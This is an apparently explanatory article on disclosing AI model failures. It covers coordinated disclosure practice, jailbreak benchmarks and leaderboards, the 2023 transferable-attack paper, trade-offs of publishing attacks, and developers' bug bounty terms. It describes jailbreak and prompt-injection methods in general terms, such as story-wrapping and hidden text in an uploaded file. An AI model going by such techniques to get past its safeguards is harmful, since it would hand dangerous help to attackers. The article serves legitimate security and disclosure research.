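# Disclosing Failures and Vulnerabilities in AI Models: Whom to Tell, What to Withhold, and Whether Rivals Can Share

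## How software flaws are disclosed, and why model behaviour is different

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling people about a security weakness in a product, usually the maker first and customers and the public later. The practice developed for ordinary software, where researchers and companies have spent some thirty years working out whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same questions about their models. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns patterns from vast amounts of text and writes an answer to whatever the user types (the prompt). Its developer trains it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and often adds other safeguards around it. People keep finding ways past these safeguards, and models also sometimes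 cause harm when nobody is trying to cause it.

Warning people about a failure in an AI model can also inform those who would exploit it. Software security has a fairly settled way of handling this problem, but it relies on patches, which are small updates that remove the weakness. Many failures of AI models have no equivalent fix.

### Three policies for a software flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed reports between people who find flaws and companies for longer than any other body. It opened in Pittsburgh in November 1988 at the direction of DARPA, the US defence research agency, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the policies that people in the field defend and their strong disagreement about which is proper.

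Under a policy of secrecy, the finder and the vendor (the company that makes the product) tell nobody else about the flaw, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. Neither attackers nor customers learn of it from them, so customers go on trusting a defective product and have no warning if somebody else finds the same weakness.

Immediate publication, or "full disclosure", is the opposite policy. The finder releases everything at once, including a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack), and the vendor typically gets less than a day's notice. Supporters argue that customers deserve to know about defects in products they have bought, and can then demand a repair. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended the policy in 2007, saying that secrecy only makes people less secure. But attackers read the same announcement, and for a while only they can act on it.

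In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and proposes a publication date, and the two work towards a joint announcement once a repair is ready. If the vendor does not reply, or they cannot agree on a date, the finder may publish anyway when the proposed period ends, so a vendor gains little by ignoring the report. CERT/CC prefers this policy and has dropped the older name, "responsible disclosure", because people argue about who behaved responsibly instead of looking for a solution. Some finders practise limited disclosure, in which they announce the weakness but withhold the proof of concept to slow attackers down while customers install the repair.

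CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that knowledge of a weakness can "increase adversarial advantage" if the people running the software have no way to remedy it. This is a reason to delay disclosure until a remedy is available, but it applies only if a remedy is coming.

### One bug from discovery to advisory

In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher is testing a program that hospitals use to exchange X-ray images. She notices that when a patient's name in a file is longer than the program was designed to handle, the program runs any commands in the excess text. The flaw exists because a programmer forgot to check the length of the name field.

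A researcher who finds a software flaw writes to the vendor's security address, naming the version she tested and attaching a file that triggers the fault. The vendor's engineers open the file on their own machines and see the same fault. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, it pays her for the report. Other vendors offer no money but promise researchers some protection from legal action.

The two sides then agree on an embargo, a period in which everyone who knows of the weakness keeps it secret. An early policy from 2000, by a hacker with the pseudonym Rain Forest Puppy, gave a vendor five working days to reply before the finder went public. A common period now is 90 days. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites researchers who gave OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, 90 days' private notice of a fault before they published it. Embargoes can fail. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting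 Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists common problems, including early publication, a second report of a bug already under embargo, and a bug that affects several vendors with incompatible policies.

During the embargo the vendor's engineers write a patch that adds the missing check, then run the researcher's file again to confirm that it no longer has any effect. The weakness also receives a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list that the US-based MITRE Corporation has run since 1999. Other bodies can issue numbers within their own field, and MITRE settles disputes. On the agreed day the vendor releases the patch with an advisory listing the affected versions and the steps hospitals should take, and the researcher publishes her own account. Installing the patch eliminates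 the bug, but the hospitals have to do it quickly because attackers can now study the patch to work out what it repaired.

### Where the pattern breaks

Every step in that story relied on some property of the bug. It had one cause and it happened every time. The vendor could fix it and send the fix to every customer who wanted it, and nobody disputed that it was a fault. Failures of AI models can lack any of these properties, and often lack several.

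A model's failure is a matter of probability. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so it may refuse a prompt nine times and then give a harmful answer to the same prompt. The error is not in any single line of code. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack distinct "exploited and non-exploited states", and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, a report that it missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may require only an update to its training data. A report that describes an easy way to get an email past the filter is valuable. Some failures, however, are unacceptable even once. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore want reports about a model's output to state how often the bad output appears.

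Measuring that frequency is harder than it sounds. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm. They sent each request plainly and then again in disguised forms, using known techniques for getting past safeguards. They called the change the resilience gap:

Resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

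Across all the models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than before. They may have been robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automated judges, which tended to count safe answers as unsafe, may have marked the answers wrongly. The test covered only eight models and single-message attacks, and its percentages are little guide to how a commercial chatbot with extra safeguards would behave. It does show that establishing a failure in a model can take a lot of statistical work, whereas one file was enough in the hospital case.

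Repairs to a model also vary in how well they work. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose. A quicker remedy is a classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Classifiers miss some attacks and block some harmless requests, and a developer who sets one to catch more attacks will also block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, which makes the Claude models, deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. A classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more routine programming work.

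Whether 99% is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If a technique succeeds once in a hundred attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Developers stack several safeguards partly because monitoring may catch a user who tries that often, whereas the hospital's patch did not need other safeguards to work.

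MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, holds that nobody can prevent such techniques completely and that developers can only reduce how often they work and how much harm follows. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, stress instead that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a technique. These positions are compatible, because a developer can often block a known technique without blocking the next variation. Software vendors are in a similar position, since no patch makes a program free of bugs. Anthropic makes the same comparison but adds that software weaknesses are generally easier to find and patch. A private report to an AI company is therefore usually worth making, but by the end of the embargo the company may only have lowered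 the failure rate. The finder cannot easily check the result because, as Cattell and colleagues note, companies run most consumer models on their own servers, where users cannot see which version they are using. A later version may also bring back a failure that had been fixed.

One technique may work on several companies' models. Software has a similar problem, because many products can contain the same code, but a software vendor can at least look up whether its product contains that code. Longpre and Appel describe failures that transfer between similar AI systems. They add that companies build models into other products, often without the public's knowledge, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs a warning. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive. The finder has to contact each developer separately,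 or publish when one company is ready and leave the others exposed. Several researchers have proposed a clearing house that would contact developers on the finder's behalf.

The maker of an open-weight model lets anyone download its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and cannot recall or update the copies afterwards. Maple and colleagues give this as one reason for caution in publishing attacks. Hospitals install software patches because they are the likely victims of an attack, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Even a perfect repair would therefore not reach the copies most likely to be misused.

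Finally, people disagree about what counts as a fault. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. About 40% ran a bug bounty, while 36% had no public channel for reports. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned techniques for getting past a model's safeguards accepted reports of those. Google said it excluded them because such a technique affects only the user's own session and full mitigation may be infeasible. Other companies, explaining why they excluded AI reports of all kinds, wrote that the behaviour was expected, that nobody could reproduce it consistently, or that they could not fix it directly. Some companies that refuse to pay for a report still accept it through another channel.

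### Flaw, vulnerability, jailbreak, incident and near miss

Part of that dispute is about words. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that treats one group of people worse than another is clearly faulty, but the fault damages none of these. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed the wider term "flaw", meaning any unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent is the model's stated purpose and expected performance, and scope is the boundaries of its intended operation, including its known limitations. Both belong in a model card, a document that the developer publishes with the model.

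The same behaviour can therefore be a flaw in one model and not in another. If a developer releases a raw model for others to build on, and warns that it has no protections, a harmful answer is within the model's scope and so isn't a flaw. The weakness of this definition is that developers write the model cards and could exclude whatever they would rather not fix. Cattell and colleagues recognise this. They would let an independent panel settle disputes, and would extend the scope to any use that becomes common, even if the developer never planned for it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem with a definition that covers violations of an implicit policy as well as a written one.

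The examples below imagine a chatbot on a pharmacy's website.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Behaviour outside the model's intended design and scope | The chatbot gives correct dosage advice in English and wrong advice in Polish |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone can exploit to cause harm | Text hidden in an uploaded prescription makes the chatbot reveal another customer's records |
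| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards | A user wraps a question about making an illegal drug in a story, and the chatbot answers it |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm | A customer follows the wrong dosage advice and falls ill |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A pharmacist spots the wrong dose before the customer takes it |

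The categories overlap. The hidden text in the prescription is both a vulnerability and a flaw, and a flaw may exist in a product for years before it leads to an incident. Jailbreaks also vary greatly. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only behaviour blocked as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

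### What a finder can disclose separately

How much a finder discloses matters more for models than for software, because a fix for a model may be partial or late. The finder can release six kinds of information separately: that a failure exists, how severe it is, its general class, the method, the exact prompts, and the harmful outputs.

Disclosing that a failure exists warns users and tells an attacker little except that there is something to find. Disclosing its severity helps a company or government decide how fast to act, but there is no agreed counterpart to CVSS for jailbreaks. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, with five levels from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A jailbreak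 can become harmless on this scale without being fixed. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of one that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became notorious in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Other developers who know the general class of a failure ("the model is weak against role-play") know where to look. The method shows how to carry out the attack, and the exact prompts let anyone repeat it without understanding it. To reproduce the problem, a developer who receives a private report normally needs the prompts, the model version and details of how the finder accessed the model. People who run a benchmark may want to withhold the prompts even from developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass the test without making it safer in general.

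Harmful outputs need separate care. Weapon instructions remain dangerous even if the model that wrote them is fixed or withdrawn. Someone who finds that a model produces sexual images of children may break the law just by attaching the images to a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found guidance on this in only one.

For their own benchmark, Maple and colleagues published overall grades for each model, broad categories of attack and the scoring rules. They withheld the specific attacks, the disguised prompts and the code, which authorised auditors and researchers can examine under controlled conditions. Because they could not take back a published result, they judged each release by the worst harm it could realistically cause. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect never to publish more than results pooled across all the models. Child-safety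 experts told them that results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and the team plans to release those results once it can attach reliable margins of error.

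## Publishing an attack that has no complete fix

Coordinated disclosure normally ends with a fix and a joint announcement. If a jailbreak has no complete fix, the finder cannot wait for one and has to weigh how much publication would help attackers against how much it would help defenders.

### A transferable attack in 2023

In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It described a way to automatically generate jailbreaks, which people had mostly written by hand until then. The team developed its attacks on open-weight models, and they also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the team had never seen. The attacks got past OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most of the harmful requests tested, but past Anthropic's Claude 2 on only about 2%.

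Before publishing, the team told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose products it had attacked. It then released the paper, working code and a website with sample exchanges. It withheld the most harmful outputs and chose sample answers vague enough to do little harm.

The team said it released so much because the technique was simple to implement, similar ones had already appeared in the research literature, and any dedicated group would eventually have found it. It also reasoned that one more method would add little harm for the time being, since handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. The team expected the danger to grow once models began acting on their own, and wanted people to understand the problem before then. It expected the prompts it had published to stop working, but did not know whether anyone could solve the underlying problem. Researchers had spent about ten years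 on similar attacks against image-recognition systems without solving it there.

That August, *Wired* reported that all three companies had blocked the prompts described in the paper but had no general defence. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's authors, sent the magazine new prompts that still worked and said the team had thousands.

Stronger defences came later, for many reasons besides this paper. A short history by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists further training, classifiers, internal searches for weaknesses, bug bounties, and pre-release testing by British and American government institutes. By January 2026, two and a half years after the paper appeared, Anthropic's method had for the first time achieved zero universal jailbreaks, according to CNAS.

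Other researchers also reused the team's materials, which included AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests for testing models. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used AdvBench and two other public collections to train a model that writes attacks. GPT-4 had been poorly suited to this task because it refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. AdvBench can therefore help someone build a better attacking model as well as help developers test defences.

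### Whether publication favours attack or defence

AI researchers were debating what to publish before this case. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but at first withheld the largest version for fear of misuse, and many researchers objected. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that the debate had borrowed its conclusions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. They argued that the same can't be assumed of AI research, and set out the factors that determine which side gains more.

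The first is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or learning it from each other. If so, publication gives them little. This was the 2023 team's main argument, and AI tools may be strengthening it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to a mailing list about open-source software security, Bachmeyer (2026) pointed out that several groups using language models had reported the same bug while the original report was under embargo. He concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for bugs found this way and fix them in public, since they cannot know who else used the same tool and kept quiet. His evidence covers only people who reported what they found, so it shows that rediscovery happens but not how often attackers do it.

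Attackers and defenders may also differ in their ability to use published research. Most criminals cannot use a theoretical result, but far more people can use working code. This weakens the 2023 team's reasoning, because the team expected dedicated groups to rediscover the technique, while the people who gained most from the code were those who could not have written it. Defenders also have to use the research, and publishing a paper does not make a company safer if the company ignores it.

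Publication can also lead more people to look for a defence. A private report reaches one company's security team, while a paper also reaches academics and rival developers. This was probably the largest benefit of publishing the 2023 attack, since no company knew how to solve the problem.

But having more people working on a defence helps only if a good one exists. Programmers can nearly always fix a software bug once it is found. Other misuse exploits things that are much harder to change, such as people's readiness to believe a convincing fake. Jailbreaks fall in between, because developers can block them only one technique at a time.

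Finally, the defence has to reach everyone who needs it. Software companies send patches over the internet, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can update it for every user at once. Nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model this way. A year before the transferable attack appeared, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) had already told policymakers in *Securing AI* that the disclosure practices software security had built up over 40 years would have to adapt to machine learning.

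The best replies came from researchers who had built text generators themselves. Rowan Zellers and colleagues released Grover, a generator of fake news articles, after finding that it was also the best detector of its own output. It distinguished real articles from generated ones with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternative. On this view, withholding a generator mostly hurts defenders, who need the attacker's tool. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students, built their own copy of GPT-2 with roughly $50,000 worth of computing and released it in August 2019. They argued that if they could do it, a determined attacker could too.

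Both replies have merit, but neither settles the matter. Zellers's point supports giving defenders the tool, which a developer can do through controlled access rather than public release. The copy of GPT-2 showed that secrecy would not have lasted long, and OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 generated mediocre text, so its case is a poor guide to publishing a jailbreak that unlocks help with a weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only the effect on misuse, and openness also speeds up science and lets the public check companies' claims.

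### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from any measurement. Let

- *a* be the share of attackers who would get the method anyway,
- *w* be the attack's success rate if the finder tells only the developer, and
- *p* be its success rate once publication has prompted wider defences.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use the attack and each tries once. If the finder tells only the developer, 1,000 × *a* of them obtain the method, and 1,000 × *a* × *w* succeed. If the finder publishes, all 1,000 have the method and 1,000 × *p* succeed. Publishing therefore lowers harm when

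*p* < *a* × *w*

| Case | *a* | *w* | *p* | Successes if only the developer knows | Successes after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable bug | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 150 | 50 |
| Unpatchable jailbreak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 150 | 400 |
| Jailbreak already widely known | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 475 | 400 |

Publishing the bug cuts successful attacks by two thirds, while publishing the unpatchable jailbreak more than doubles them. Dividing both sides by *w* shows that publication lowers harm only if it reduces the success rate by more than 1 − *a*, where *a* is the share of attackers who would get the method anyway. If that share is 30%, defences must cut the success rate by more than 70%. If it is 95%, a cut of just over 5% is enough. For the unpatchable jailbreak in the table, publication would lower harm only if more than 80% of attackers were going to get the method anyway.

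The formula leaves out the time it takes to build defences. Until they are ready, anyone can use the published attack at its original success rate. Over one year, publishing the patchable bug does more harm than good if the defences take longer than about 81 days, assuming half of attempts succeed until then. A vendor avoids this by keeping an embargo until the patch is ready, but a jailbreak may never have a complete patch.

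It also assumes that each attacker tries only once. Suppose a jailbreak had the same values as the patchable bug, so that its success rate fell to 5% after publication. With ten independent attempts each, about 40% of attackers would succeed at least once. If only the developer knew, nearly all of the 30% who had the method would succeed. That is fewer people, so the comparison would now favor telling only the developer. The bug's 5% is different because it mostly represents unpatched computers, and trying ten times against a patched computer achieves nothing.

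A single value of *p* also hides differences between developers. The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured these in July 2026 by combining more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or hacking. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, and FAR.AI put the cost above $14,200 on the other two models.

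These techniques were all public, so the results give some idea of how well defences work after publication. They support the view of Barton-Cooper and Gleave (Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive) that companies can usually block a technique once they know of it, but they also show that some companies don't. If one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so the relevant *p* is the success rate on the least secure model that can do the job. A result of zero also doesn't mean that a model is secure. In the same month, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

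Finally, the formula counts all attackers and all successes equally. Attackers who would find a method unaided are probably the most capable, so publication may add many who can do less damage. A successful jailbreak may also give an attacker only what other tools already offer. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft severity scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, whose most important component is the capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools.

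### What researchers release now

Finders have options between publishing everything and telling only the developer, and recent projects divide their materials into tiers. *The Patch Model Is Breaking*, an article MLCommons published in June 2026, called for a new way to disclose findings from AI evaluations. When Maple and colleagues released the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark that October, they cited the article for the risk that findings meant to help developers can also show attackers which systems are weak and which attacks work. They note that a benchmark publicly compares many systems, while a conventional security report concerns a single defect. The danger is greatest when an attack transfers between models or works on open-weight models, and all eight models in the benchmark were open-weight.

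Maple and colleagues also withheld their prompts to keep developers from training models to pass the test. They cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. JailbreakBench, an academic benchmark from 2024, by contrast requires anyone submitting an attack to publish it so that others can reproduce the result. SORRY-Bench, another test of refusals, restricts access to its data.

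Owiredu-Ashley took a less restrictive approach than MLCommons. In 15 conversations, the specially trained attacker model tried to get harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and it succeeded in four. The paper withholds the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, but releases the code, the conversation logs and the attacker model.

| Material | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Owiredu-Ashley, 2026 | Maple and colleagues, 2026 |
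|---|---|---|---|
| Results for named models | Published | Published | Overall results only |
| Attack prompts | Examples published | Withheld | Authorised reviewers only |
| Code for the attacks | Published | Published, with the attacker model | Authorised reviewers only |

Withholding the prompts achieves little in Owiredu-Ashley's case, because anyone with the attacker model can have it write new ones. The model also removes an obstacle, since commercial models mostly refuse to do this work. But the release lets other researchers rerun most of the experiment, which matters because the study had only one conversation for each combination of task and model.

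Organisations also differ on whether to warn the developer first. The research organisation Transluce reserves advance notice mainly for security vulnerabilities. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines these as reproducible weaknesses that nearly everyone agrees are undesirable, that could soon help someone cause concrete harm, and that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce classes most of the problems it finds as behavioural flaws instead, and says it wants to preserve its freedom to publish and to hold developers to account. The reasoning is that a private warning is of little use if the developer has no specific repair to make. But Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities because they are so severe, even though a complete fix may not exist.

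Longpre and Appel found that many researchers who discover flaws do not report them, or tell only one developer when several are affected. Companies are partly to blame. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that only 18% of the vendors whose policies it examined explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. A researcher with a jailbreak may reasonably doubt that anyone will read the report, and some bounty programmes accept reports only under secrecy terms that would prevent later publication.

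### What withholding costs

Withholding materials makes jailbreak results harder to check, which matters because the scoring can be unreliable. Maple and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether each answer was harmful, then compared a sample of the verdicts with human ones. The judges marked 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe answers as harmful. The team published these error rates but withheld the judges' instructions, the models it used as judges and the thresholds for a verdict, so outsiders cannot rerun the scoring to find out what caused the errors. The human verdicts are uncertain too, because a single person labelled most of the sample.

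The public also learns less about individual companies. MLCommons removed the names of the tested systems from an earlier version of its results, according to its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The October 2026 version names all eight and gives each an overall grade, but it pools their results for each type of harm. A hospital or school choosing between the eight can learn that unsafe answers about weapons capable of mass casualties rose from 3.65% to 17.85% under attack, but not which models gave them.

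Secrecy only partly explains this. Maple and colleagues could not yet attach reliable margins of error to a single model's results, because there were too few requests for each type of harm and the judges made too many mistakes.

FAR.AI accepted the opposite risk. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it complains that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor, and says it created a public ranking to hold them accountable. Naming Grok and Gemini as the easier targets puts pressure on xAI and Google to improve them, but it also shows attackers which models to target. Because the techniques were already public and the search took few resources, a serious attacker could have learned this without FAR.AI, but most customers could not have.

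Governments have also begun to set expectations. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of an international series, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust their results. Controlled access, as in the MLCommons benchmark, is the usual compromise, but how independent the scrutiny is then depends on who gets access. By the October release, the reviewers of the attack code had included a member organisation of MLCommons. Maple and colleagues suggest that timestamped submissions could protect finders' credit without requiring them to publish the attack.

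## A researcher with a jailbreak: bounties, secrecy terms and unanswered reports

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the company behind the Grok models. He wrote to xAI's safety address and attached screenshots of several answers he considered egregiously harmful, including redacted evidence of clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply.

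xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, does not appear to have responded to this account in public. It had invited such reports. In a contact file for security researchers that was valid until June 2026, xAI told finders to send jailbreaks to that address, and on xAI's *Trust & Safety* page the company promises: "We take every report seriously." The story rests on Barton-Cooper's word, and the lack of a reply doesn't prove that nobody acted, since xAI could have blocked the technique without telling him. When he and Gleave described the episode in August 2026, they gave no details of the method. Both have a stake in better terms for outside testers, Gleave because his organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release.

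### What each developer offers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all exclude jailbreaks from their main security bounties. Those bounties cover ordinary software flaws, such as one that lets a user into someone else's account. xAI pays between $250 and $20,000 for such flaws, depending on severity. A researcher with a jailbreak has to report it another way, and only OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreak reports.

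OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it would replace its temporary bounty campaigns for biological jailbreaks with an ongoing private programme, and it doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to reveal what they learn. To win the full reward in the earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant had to find one prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biological test questions in a fresh conversation without setting off its moderation system. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes.

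Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. It runs on HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many companies, and participants must again apply and sign an NDA. They get free access to a version of the latest model with the same classifiers as the public one, and a list of harmful biological questions to try on it. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric and decides on payment at its discretion.

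Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own pages mention only biology. A jailbreak that produced only chemical weapon instructions might therefore not qualify for either.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher who fails to get into a bounty, or refuses to sign, has nowhere to report such a jailbreak safely. This is partly right. Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its security bounty gives an email address to which anyone can send a jailbreak, with enough detail to reproduce it. Anthropic also promises there to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow its rules. But the policy puts jailbreaks outside the scope of the bounty, so a researcher cannot be sure that either promise applies to a jailbreak report.

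OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, which also excludes jailbreaks. Among other things, it pays for reports of text that hijacks another person's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf), provided the attack works at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this threshold far too high because a less reliable attack can still do great damage. That is a fair objection to the rule for agents, but the essay suggests that the threshold applies to every kind of report, and in OpenAI's announcement it does not.

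Anthropic's terms for hacking jailbreaks are much looser. In July 2026, after the US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic opened another HackerOne programme, which pays nothing, for jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's announcement didn't set out the terms, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other developers.

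Google and Meta have no dedicated route for reporting jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) records that Google's bounty accepted several kinds of attack on AI, including theft of a model and extraction of its training data, but not jailbreaks. Meta's bounty covered only privacy and security problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that both companies still excluded jailbreaks in August 2026.

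| Route | Who may submit | Scope | Who grades | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biological test | OpenAI | No, under the NDA | Unclear |
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Anthropic | Only with consent, even after a fix | Apparently only with consent |
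| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Hacking jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Yes, at an agreed time | Yes |
| Anthropic, email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | Not stated | Not clear for jailbreaks | Not clear for jailbreaks |
| Google, buttons and forms in the product | Any user | Individual answers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded | – | – | – |
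| xAI, email | Anyone | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

In the cases where a report is known to be graded, the company that received it does the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this tempts companies to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. FAR.AI has personal contacts at most of the large developers, but Gleave says these developers still dispute its severity ratings and set their own timetable for repairs.

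Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks would let outsiders read the criteria, but Anthropic would still assign the scores in its own programme. The scores on four measures add up to a minimum severity level, which the company can raise but not lower. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero for how easily attackers could obtain it, so the same jailbreak can be rated more severe once the finder publishes it.

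### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google doubts that a complete fix for jailbreaks is possible and says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers to collect reports through its products.

Reports can also be hard to reproduce because a model's answers vary. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff who cannot reproduce a report don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the finder was mistaken, or the failure happens about once in a hundred attempts. In the last case, an employee needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Across thousands of reports, that is a lot of work, although a company can automate the attempts. A universal jailbreak is easier to reproduce because it works reliably.

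Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that repairs must take so long, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right that no repair will be complete, it could use a report to block the technique described. OpenAI once reasoned much as Google does. In a 2024 copy of its bounty rules on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, it wrote that model safety issues were not discrete bugs it could fix directly, and it sent finders to a separate form. It now offers $50,000 for the kind of jailbreak it worries about most but still excludes others. Google's argument seems to be a good reason not to pay for every rude answer, but a weak reason to have no way to receive a serious report.

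Google's preferred reporting routes, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried, are poorly suited to serious reports. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. A separate form for unlawful content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the jailbreak method, which engineers would need to know to block it.

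In its anniversary post, Google summed up researchers' feedback as "do more" and said there were good reasons for leaving some areas out of scope.

### How 264 companies handle reports

Most companies that sell AI products are much smaller than these five. Piao and colleagues took their list of 264 companies from the product categories of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in contact files, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's website. They found 168 policies. The other 96 companies make up the 36% with no public channel for reports.

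The researchers then searched the policies for passages about AI and sorted them by topic. Two researchers classified the same 100 passages independently and mostly agreed. The team also checked archived versions to see how the policies had changed, and compared the results with 320 publicly reported AI incidents involving companies on the list.

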